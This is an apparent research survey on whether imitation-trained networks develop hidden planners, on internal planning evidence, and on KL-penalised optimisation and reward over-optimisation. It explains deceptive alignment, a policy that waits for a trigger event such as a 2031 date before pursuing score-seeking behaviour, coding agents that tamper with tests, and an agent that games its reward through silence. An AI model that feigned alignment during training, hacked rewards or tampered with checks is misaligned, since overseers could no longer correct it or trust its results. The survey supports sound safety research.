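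### Could a hidden planner survive training?

Hubinger and colleagues describe a planner that behaves well only while training can still change it. They call this *deceptive alignment*, and illustrate it with an agent on a grid of nine squares. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but the agent's own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five attempts. Training can modify the agent only after each of the first two attempts. If the agent goes to B first, training replaces its goal with A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the remaining three attempts. For an agent that knows all this, the best strategy is to behave well until training ends.

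The strategy makes sense only under three conditions. The planner's goal must extend beyond the next update to its weights. The planner must also represent that training is selecting it for some objective, and have some idea what that objective is. Finally, it must expect the threat of modification to end.

Hubinger and colleagues' examples involve reinforcement learning, so Cohen and Hutter constructed an equivalent for imitation. In their example, two networks might fit a record of human behaviour equally well. One simulates the person and outputs the result. The other contains the same simulation and also a planner, which outputs the simulation's answers during training and takes control of the output afterwards.

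Cohen and Hutter first argue that the planner would have no particular reason to hold the beliefs this requires. If the planner exists at all, it exists because it helped the network predict people. Predicting people doesn't require believing that the world continues after the next update, or that a later version of the network would be the same agent. Each such belief also makes the planner more complicated, and so less likely to arise.

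They also argue that training would gradually remove the planner. During training, the planner only approves the simulation's answers, which requires no planning. Training that favours simple networks would therefore replace it with a fixed "yes", or reuse its weights for something helpful, such as spotting exceptions. The planner could not easily prevent this, because it can only approve an answer or interfere, and approving gives it no control over the many separate adjustments in each update.

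A planner that shares its weights with the simulation would be harder to remove, but Cohen and Hutter expect it to fade too. They compare this to a network trained to recognise what is in pictures and to name the artist in audio recordings. If the audio training stops, the network gradually loses the ability to name artists as the shared weights adapt to pictures.

How fast this would happen depends on the details. A weight with no influence on the output gets no push from the cloning loss in either direction. What removes it is usually *weight decay*, a slight shrinking of every weight at each training step. If each step shrinks a weight by a fraction δ, then after t steps

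$$w_t = w_0\,(1-\delta)^t$$

If each training step shrinks an unused weight by a fraction δ of one in 100,000, the weight keeps 37% of its original size after 100,000 steps and less than 0.005% after a million. A useless planner should therefore disappear in a long training run but might survive a short one. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

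A useful planner is a harder case. If a network predicts people partly by planning on their behalf, as Dai suggested, training will preserve the planning machinery, and only a private goal attached to it would be useless. Such a goal would often hinder prediction, because people in a broad record want different things and the planner would have to set its own goal aside in almost every example. A planner that infers the goal from the context would do the same job more simply. This favours borrowed goals, though less strongly if everyone in the record wants the same thing.

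### What changes when the record contains only successes?

Cohen and Hutter concede that their argument about explaining the whole record would not apply to a dataset in which every action is perfectly planned. They doubt that anyone could assemble such a dataset, because people generally can't recognise a perfectly planned action. But developers can select for good planning without recognising it, by keeping only the attempts that scored well.

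Selecting high-scoring behaviour reduces the penalty for planning better than a human. Suppose engineers filter the chess record so that best moves make up a larger share of it, while each bad move remains as common as the others. The near-perfect planner described earlier still assigns the best move a probability of 99%.

| Best moves in the record | Planner's average penalty per move | Moves needed to cancel a 100-bit advantage |
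|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.0 bits | 33 |
| 90% | 0.21 bits | 480 |
| 98% | 0.0056 bits | 17,700 |
| 99% | 0 | No number is enough |

The evidence that the players were human disappears along with their mistakes, but "near-perfect" here means only that the network plays excellent chess. If engineers select once from human attempts, they get a record of skilled people who still behave like people, with nothing resembling a takeover. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion about extinction still holds fairly well under that kind of selection.

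Examples of restraint matter more than examples of error. Each attempt in which the coding agent could have tampered with the tests but passed honestly is evidence against the explanation that it does whatever makes the tests pass. In the earlier calculation of repeated self-training, honest attempts fell from over 99% of the successes at the start to 4% after ten rounds. If tampering always passes and honest work sometimes fails, selection by score steadily removes the examples that would teach the network that there is a limit to what the agent will do to pass.

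The reply about idle goals is also weaker when the training data are high-scoring attempts at one kind of task. A fixed goal makes it harder to predict a broad human record, because people want different things. But high-scoring attempts all serve the same end, so a planner that always aimed for a high score would predict them well, and training would favour keeping that goal. The network might also learn to aim at passing the tests when the developers wanted working programs, just as the agent in the maze might learn to look for red things.

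Unlike filtered cloning, which discards failures, return conditioning trains on them and labels them with their scores. A network that always planned for a high score would predict those failures badly. It does better if it aims for whatever score is requested, which is closer to following a goal it is given than having one of its own. This offers little protection if the user always asks for the highest score.

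Repeated rounds of training on its own successes also let a network influence what it learns next, which is impossible when it learns from a fixed human record. A planner that scored well in order to preserve itself would then be responding to a real effect of its scores on later training, so it is harder to argue that it could never have evidence of such an effect. It would still have to represent that effect and have a goal that extended over later rounds. Cloning the planner's recorded actions would reproduce its motive only if that motive helped to predict those actions.

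Two other replies depended on the imitated behaviour having human limits, which selecting for success can remove. Successful attempts by AI agents contain plans that worked, possibly including some no human would have thought of, and the planning behind them need not be lazy. The same is true when a model learns from another company's agents.

A formal guarantee for imitation also depends on whose behaviour the system copies. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), Cohen and Hutter studied an imitator that can hand decisions back to its demonstrator, much as Shah's ideal imitator would ask for guidance. They proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, there is also an upper bound on its probability under the imitator. This holds even though the imitator starts out knowing nothing and soon asks for help only rarely. The guarantee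 can keep tampering rare if the demonstrator is a careful programmer, but it does not cover tampering if the demonstrator is the previous round's coding agent and that agent already tampers in most of its attempts, because tampering is then no longer unlikely.

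## Do networks trained by imitation learn to plan?

Millidge argued in 2022 that the design of today's networks makes it hard for them to develop a powerful internal planner. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't repeat a step until the result is good enough, and it has no obvious way to branch as a tree search does. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so an exhaustive search covers 27,000 lines of play at three moves deep and about 22 billion at seven, which is more than a 15-layer network could examine. Millidge was fairly unsure of the argument and accepted that larger networks or new designs might weaken it.

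One commenter replied that nobody knows what planning requires, and that networks without loops can compute a surprisingly wide range of things. A narrow search over two or three promising lines might fit into a few layers. Another commenter pointed out that a language model has a loop once it writes text, because it reads its own words before producing the next one.

Purposeful behaviour alone can't show that a network plans, so researchers have looked inside networks to test for *look-ahead*, in which a network represents a future step and uses it to choose the present one. A few have also tested whether a network compares several possible futures, which is closer to *search*.

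### Strong chess without a search program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers to evaluate chess moves in one pass, where the engine Stockfish searches. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. The networks learned to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To play, a program uses the network to rate every legal move and picks the best, without searching through the moves that could follow.

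The largest network, with 16 layers and 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast chess games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the version of Stockfish it was trained to imitate. Memorisation can't explain the puzzle result, because only 1.33% of the starting positions appeared in the training data.

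This network learned from an engine's ratings of moves. Ruoss and colleagues also tried behavioural cloning, training a smaller network to predict only Stockfish's best move. It solved 65.7% of the puzzles, while a network of the same size trained on ratings solved 83.3%. Much of the gap seems to come from the amount of data, since each position supplies one best move but about 30 ratings.

If such a network searched layer by layer, extra layers might let it look further. Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth of small networks but kept the number of parameters constant. The network with 2 layers solved 54.7% of the puzzles, and those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5%. Depth helped up to a point, which is consistent with either a short internal search or elaborate pattern recognition.

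### Future moves inside a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They studied the neural network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, without the tree search that normally accompanies it. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what information it stores at each square.

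The network learned to imitate tree search rather than people. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that it learned by a method close to expert iteration, matching the share of the search spent on each move in self-play games.

Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. Each had a single best line of at least three moves, counting the opponent's reply. For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the network chose a different move. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced its internal values for one square, at one layer, with those from the altered position. If this *activation patching* changes the network's choice, the square held information that the network was using.

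They measured the effect on the log-odds of the correct move, where p is the probability the network gives it:

$$\text{log-odds} = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, had an average effect of only 0.55.

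The researchers also found an attention head, a component that copies information between squares, that often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Zeroing one number in this head, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier could read the third move's destination from the network's internal values 92% of the time, versus 15% for a network with random weights.

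This is good evidence of look-ahead, because disturbing what the network stored about a future move changed its current choice. The evidence covers only hard positions with one best line, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined look-ahead using 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves. Patching the square where the third move of one line would land often made the network favour the first move of the other line, as expected if the network compares where the two lines lead. The fifth and seventh moves also influenced the network, with the seventh near the limit of its look-ahead. But Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. A network that has seen many similar attacks might store their usual continuations instead of working them out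 each time.

These experiments do not show what a network would learn from human games alone, either. Researchers have also found planning in networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, but at least one of those studies was about reinforcement learning rather than imitation.

### Finding the right move and playing another

A network can look ahead correctly and still play a different move. Sandmann and colleagues connected each of Leela's layers directly to the output stage to see which move the network would have played if it had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer, but the network finally played something else. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in a forced checkmate.

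The network did look ahead in these puzzles. The same tests that Jenner and colleagues had used found the future moves inside the network and showed that they still affected its output. In 97% of the puzzles, the part of the network that estimates winning chances also rated the position after the correct move higher. But the last layers shifted towards safe play, and the network usually replaced a sacrifice or a check with a quiet move.

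Sandmann and colleagues tested whether this caution was the cause by adjusting the internal values near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment let it solve 519 that it had previously failed, but it also failed 129 that it had previously solved.

The training objective did not cause these errors. When the researchers ran these puzzles through the search that Leela learns from, an average of 93.1% of the search effort went to the correct move. The network had probably never trained on such positions, and it applied a habit that works in ordinary games. Its look-ahead therefore does not control everything else in the network, and learned habits sometimes override it.

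### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how the company's chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. (A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept.) When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" and changed the words leading up to it.

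They also inserted words that had nothing to do with the poem, such as "green". *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that this worked in 70% of 25 poems, although the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude 3.5 Haiku's training went beyond predicting text, and outsiders cannot inspect the model. Others therefore tried to repeat the result on open models, and they disagree about what they found.

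In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal values after lines ending in one rhyme and after lines ending in another, then added this difference at a single point near the end of the first line of a couplet. Most models switched to the new rhyme about as reliably as they normally rhymed, and the words in the middle of the second line changed too. The researchers also removed the first line and the final word, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model restored a suitable rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line were already leading towards the rhyme. Maar and colleagues concluded that this kind of planning is universal.

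The switch in rhyme could also occur without planning. Maar and colleagues intervened either at the line break or at the last word before it, whichever worked better. If they altered the model's representation of the last word, a model with no plan could write the next line and choose a rhyme only when it reached the end, using that altered representation.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the last word of the first line and the line break separately, in models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each of three families, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the line break. When they replaced the internal values there with values from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, followed the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples, but the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models almost never did. Those two models kept relying on the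 last word of the first line, even though the rhyme was also present at the line break. The estimate for Gemma rests on only five pairs of poems, but the contrast between the models is large.

Jacopin's replication paper first reported the same kind of planning site in two small models. A correction in July 2026 explained that the site that affected the rhyme was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word, and that changing the line break had no effect. The corrected result shows the models choosing a word just before writing it, which is not evidence that they plan the line.

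Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to the small model Gemma 2 2B. It also ended its line with "habit", but the features for that word affected the output only when the model was about to write it. The same model did sometimes plan on programming tasks. In one task, sorting a list of pairs by their second element, it wrote a comma because it was preparing to specify the element to sort by. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the token it was preparing to write, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed.

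Planning over a very short distance is easier to demonstrate. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, asked models to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose correctly between "a" and "an". The smallest Qwen3 models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model was right more than 80% of the time when the answer was "an". Suppressing its features for the coming noun made it less accurate on these sentences, and strengthening those features corrected many errors. In couplets, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead.

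Some of this ability comes from imitating text. Maar and colleagues found planning in base models, which developers have not turned into assistants. Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma 2 2B planned when writing code, though less successfully than the version trained to follow instructions. The later training therefore seems to have improved an existing ability.

### Searching in writing

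A model that writes out its reasoning can try an option, record that it failed and go back. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model from scratch to do this in Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 4, 6 and 7 and a target of 34, the model might try 4 + 6 = 10, then 10 × 7 = 70, reject this, return to the start, and find 4 × 7 = 28 and 28 + 6 = 34.

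Simple search programs produced the training records, which included the programs' mistakes. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that only 57% of the 500,000 examples reached a correct solution. The model trained on them was still 25% more accurate than models trained only on the best path to each answer. Filtered cloning would have discarded the failed searches and their examples of how to recover from a mistake.

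*Beyond A\** (2024) describes Searchformer, a model that learned in a similar way from A\*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes. Its training text recorded each time A\* added a position to its list of possibilities or removed one. After fine-tuning, the model found the best solution to 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles and used up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A\* program it had first imitated. Models that learned to write the solution directly did worse, even with five to ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training data.

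These models clearly compare options, because their searches are written out as text. However, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) notes that an exhaustive search can produce more text than a transformer can process at once. Gandhi and colleagues therefore used programs that search more selectively, which made the records shorter but the searches less successful.

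Some sceptics argue that a system that spends a constant amount of time on each token can't reason in a principled way on its own. Writing out the search overcomes this objection for tasks where the model can write as many tokens as it needs. It also makes planning easier to monitor, but only if the model actually makes its decision in the text. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. In those cases, the answer probably shaped the reasoning from the start.

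### Whose goals does the planning serve?

Some networks plan to a limited extent despite having a fixed number of layers. Leela's network looks several moves ahead in one pass and probably compares some alternatives. But Millidge's claim was about powerful planners, and researchers have found nothing close to a full tree search within a single pass. Most of the language models in these studies are small by the standards of late 2026, and planning improved with size in several of the studies, so larger models may exceed these limits.

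The evidence about goals is much weaker, because none of these experiments tested for an objective that persists from one task to the next. The mechanisms they found seem instead to take their targets from the situation. When researchers replaced "rabbit" with "green", Claude 3.5 Haiku usually wrote a line that led to "green". The Countdown model's target is whatever number the puzzle sets.

When several moves all looked certain to win, Ruoss and colleagues' chess network sometimes switched between ways of winning without completing any of them, and the game could end in a draw. The network's only input is the current position, so it cannot carry a plan over from one move to the next. The researchers dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose among the winning moves.

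That failure doesn't rule out a lasting objective in other networks. An objective stored in the weights would be available at every move without any memory of earlier moves. To find one, researchers would need to identify something inside a network that stays the same across many tasks, then change it and see whether the network's plans change to match.

Jenner and colleagues suggest using Leela to study the risks of learned planners. But ordinary chess games would not reveal such a planner's goal, because a network that pursued victory would usually play the same moves as one that only predicted what a search for victory would choose. Researchers would need positions in which the two would play different moves, like the maze with blue doors that Hubinger and colleagues imagined.

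## Does keeping an optimiser close to an imitator make it safe?

Developers cannot yet check a large network for unwanted goals, but they can limit how far reward-maximising training moves it from behaviour they know. The usual compromise is to train a base policy by imitation, then train it further for reward while penalising it for moving away from that base. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard objective, which in this report's notation is

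$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here π₀ is the base policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy may drift from the base policy and exploit flaws in a learned score. The best policy under this objective is the exponential weighting described earlier, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets as a Bayesian update of the base policy.

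KL divergence is the average amount of evidence an observer would gain for the right answer when watching the trained policy act and trying to work out whether it or the base policy chose the actions. The unit is the *nat* when the logarithms are natural. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a language model usually receives its score at the end of an answer, while training applies the KL penalty to each token.

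### What a few nats can buy

The way to make an event certain with the least KL divergence from the base policy is to keep the base policy's behaviour in the cases where the event happens and drop all the others. If the base policy gives the event a probability of p, the divergence is −log p nats, or about 6.9 nats for a probability of 1 in 1,000. The formula contains no measure of harm, so deleting a company's database requires the same divergence as telling an odd joke if the two are equally rare under the base policy.

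Making an event more likely without making it certain costs less. Raising its probability from p to a costs at least

$$a\log\frac{a}{p} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-p}$$

| Probability under the base policy | Cost of raising it to 10% | Cost of raising it to 50% | Cost of making it certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 nats | 2.8 nats | 6.9 nats |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.1 nats | 6.2 nats | 13.8 nats |

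A developer watching the average divergence per token would hardly notice this in a long episode, since 6.9 nats over 1,000 tokens averages 0.007 nats per token. Whether the event earns enough extra points to outweigh the penalty depends on β, as in the earlier example with ten tests.

### Why a careful imitator leaves room for bad behaviour

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter have argued that a pure imitator of humans would probably be safe, but they are much less confident about an optimiser kept close to one. They explain why in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, written with Yoshua Bengio and another colleague in 2024 and published at a 2025 conference. Their argument starts from the difference between the person developers trust and the imitator that stands in for that person.

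Suppose a programmer never edits tests, but an imitator of the programmer and an optimised policy both edit them 1% of the time. The optimised policy's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the programmer's is only 0.01 nats. But the optimised policy's divergence from the programmer is infinite, because it sometimes edits tests and the programmer never does. Good imitation and a strict penalty on divergence from the imitator therefore don't guarantee that the final policy stays close to the person.

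More careful imitation would not necessarily close the gap. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the person's actions. It first weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so simpler explanations count for more. It then updates the weights as it observes the person, and predicts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

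Their theorem concerns the moment when some event E happens for the first time. From then on, there is a policy that scores as close to the maximum as anyone likes while staying within a limited divergence from the imitator. In symbols, for any target v below the best achievable score, some policy π scores more than v and satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) < \frac{d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h))}{\log 2}$$

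Here ξ is the imitator, U is the scoring rule, and ξ(h) is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, so simple objects have a low K. The constant d covers the code for a search procedure and some bookkeeping. The limit applies to the agent's entire remaining life.

The proof builds a rival to every explanation of the person's behaviour:

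1. Take any program that explains what the person has done so far.
2. Write a second program that acts identically until E happens, then searches for a high-scoring policy and follows it. Suppose this takes Δ extra bits.
3. The second program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
4. E has never happened, so both programs have made the same predictions and the data cannot favour either.
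5. When E happens, at least that share of the imitator's belief therefore supports score-seeking behaviour, and an optimiser can make that behaviour certain at a limited cost.

If Δ is 20 bits, the share is about one in a million. Making the behaviour certain takes about 14 nats, well below the theorem's limit of 29. The event can be trivial, such as the first task dated 2031, and an agent could wait for it.

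This is consistent with Cohen and Hutter's case for pure imitation. An imitator acting alone would follow a one-in-a-million explanation about one time in a million. The danger comes from adding an optimiser that searches for such explanations because they score well.

More training data helps very little. Neither the amount of data nor the person's good character appears in the limit. A longer record leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, which raises K(E), but Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

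The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy is within reach. Cohen and colleagues treat that policy as dangerous because they also assume that an agent could keep its score near the maximum permanently only by taking control of how people score it. Their imitator is an ideal that no computer can run, and even for that ideal, the theorem's constants could matter. If the search code and scoring rule took 500 bits, the limit would be about 720 nats, far more than a short conversation normally uses. An agent that averaged 0.1 nats per token would reach that limit after about 7,200 tokens, so the result is more worrying for agents that run for a long time.

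Other measures of distance can be worse than KL divergence. *Total variation distance* adds up the differences between two sets of probabilities, so a small limit on it still lets a policy occasionally do something the base policy would never do. Cohen and colleagues proved that, under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the expected score. A finite KL divergence at least rules out anything the base policy would never do, but this excludes little when the base policy is a Bayesian imitator, which treats very few behaviours as impossible.

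### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the open model Mixtral played the student. A separate model rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the base policy, so the agent had to stay close to what Mixtral would write for the teacher.

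The researchers first tried the usual per-token penalty but could not find a good setting. The reward outweighed a weak penalty once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, and a stronger penalty stopped the agent from learning at all. They instead built a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats per conversation into the agent. They analysed three agents with each budget, after discarding a fourth 10-nat agent that had learned too little.

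When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the imitator, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5, so mutual silence reliably earned reward. Much of the divergence came from the agent's first few empty messages. After those, the imitator was also likely to continue with silence, so each further empty message added almost no divergence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the 256 tokens. With 10 nats, it used the same strategy less consistently.

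The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | More optimised teacher judged better | Less optimised teacher judged better |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral alone | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral alone | 15.3% | 84.7% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 82.3% |

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that would otherwise happen in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a remark such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. But their doubt is a guess about Mixtral's training data, which could include strange or broken transcripts.

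Lengthening the conversation while keeping the total divergence budget fixed did not make the agent behave more normally. Empty messages were about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the average divergence per token fell. Developers should therefore monitor the total divergence over an episode. The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can push an imitator into a simple, unusual pattern with little total divergence. It does not test whether the highest-scoring strategies are usually simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its score.

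### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the penalty but changing the imitator. To follow their principle, "Don't do anything I *mightn't* do", they use the imitator that Cohen and Hutter had designed to hand decisions back to its demonstrator.

This imitator keeps a set of plausible explanations of the person. An explanation qualifies if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every better-ranked explanation. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any explanation in the set gives:

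$$\nu_\alpha(a \mid h) = \min_{\nu\,\in\,\text{plausible set}} \nu(a \mid h)$$

These minimums can add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the person what to do with the remaining probability. Suppose two equally plausible explanations of a programmer disagree about an unfamiliar task:

| Action | First explanation | Second explanation | Ordinary average | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
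| Fix the program | 90% | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| Consult a colleague | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Edit the tests | 0% | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| Ask the programmer | – | – | – | 30% |

An optimiser with the ordinary average as its base policy could edit the tests every time at a KL divergence of 1.9 nats, but with the cautious imitator as its base policy, it could not do so at any finite divergence.

The guarantee holds because the cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any description in the plausible set gives it. If the true description of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A policy within b nats of the imitator is then also within b nats of the person. The true description stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times that description's starting weight.

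The imitator also asks for help less often over time. Cohen and Hutter proved that the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking has a finite expected value, so those probabilities must shrink towards zero, although it may never stop asking. They simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million possible descriptions of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, or on about 4% of the occasions when a client needed a restaurant, and no client left. The proven limit is far weaker than this result, because it grows with 1/α³ and α was 10⁻¹⁴.

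Nobody knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. It would have to keep track of every plausible explanation of human behaviour, whereas ordinary training produces one network with one set of predictions. Several separately trained networks could stand in for those explanations, but they might all miss the same one. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse that approach where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant explanation.

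The approach has drawbacks even in theory. Someone must be available to answer, and the true description of the person must be among the programs the imitator considers. The restriction also excludes good results that depend on unfamiliar methods. We might gladly reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps no researcher would have taken.

### How quality falls as the score rises

Cohen and colleagues offer their argument as a partial explanation for *over-optimisation*, in which a system's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. The classic measurements of this effect are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

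Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judge. They used 90,000 of its comparisons to train smaller reward models, or proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-N sampling, and measured the results with the original judge. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true score followed

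$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha_1 - \beta_1 d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha_2 - \beta_2\log d)$$

Both curves rise and then fall. The constants depend on the proxy, and larger proxies allowed more optimisation before quality fell. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using up to 1,000 candidates per question, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

Selecting the best of N outputs from an imitator improved results faster than reinforcement learning as KL divergence increased, but it also started to go wrong at a lower KL divergence. The formulas also imply a steeper fall, since best-of-N loses its whole gain at four times the divergence of its own peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times.

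Part of the explanation is that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning changes many aspects of the model's behaviour that affect neither the proxy score nor the true score, and each change adds to the divergence. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the proxy and true scores but reached a higher peak true score.

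Best-of-N does have a safety advantage that these average curves miss. An answer can win only if it is among the N candidates, so selection multiplies the probability of any answer by at most N. Its KL divergence is also at most log N − (N − 1)/N, a limit that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses to relate it to penalised reinforcement learning. Even 60,000 candidates produce only about 10 nats. Suppose the base policy uses an exploit in 1 of every 1,000 answers and the exploit always gets the top score:

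| Candidates | KL divergence, at most | Best-of-N uses the exploit | Most that any policy with this divergence could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 1% | 29% |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 10% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 63% | 90% |

Best-of-N is therefore further from the worst case at a given divergence, even though its average quality peaked sooner in the experiments. As with a quantiliser, developers lose this protection if they keep training the model on its selected answers.

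### Does the penalty improve the trade-off?

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like early stopping. The policy stopped moving sooner, but at any given divergence its true score was no better than without the penalty. They warned that this might depend on their training settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar failure in a newer 8-billion-parameter model trained against a language-model judge. The researchers tried penalty weights from 0 to 0.1, and evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at each weight tested.

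Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too.

The developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based scores, since it slows training and may not improve the result, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). Ackermann and colleagues suggest penalising the size of the training gradient instead. This favours policies whose score would change little if their weights changed slightly, on the theory that exploits tend to be narrow peaks in the score. Their method beat a KL penalty in tests with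 reward models, rule-based scores and language-model judges, but it might not avoid a broad, stable exploit.

Another approach is to correct the score during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they used the reward model alone, its score kept rising while results on outside tests eventually fell. They then had a language model look for bad behaviours that the reward model seemed to reward and write penalties for them. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and results on the outside tests improved.

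### How much optimisation can a score support?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how large a KL budget should be for a reward model trained on M comparisons. In a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve, they proved that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

where K is the KL budget. Once K passes log M, the data cannot support further improvement and extra optimisation risks exploiting errors. The safe budget therefore grows very slowly. In their experiments, they increased the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000, which raises the square root of log M by only 40%.

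The best gains in those experiments closely followed the predicted pattern, both for best-of-N and for an idealised version of KL-penalised reinforcement learning that reweights sampled answers without training a network. This suggests that the difference Gao and colleagues saw comes more from how training changes a network than from any basic difference between selecting and optimising.

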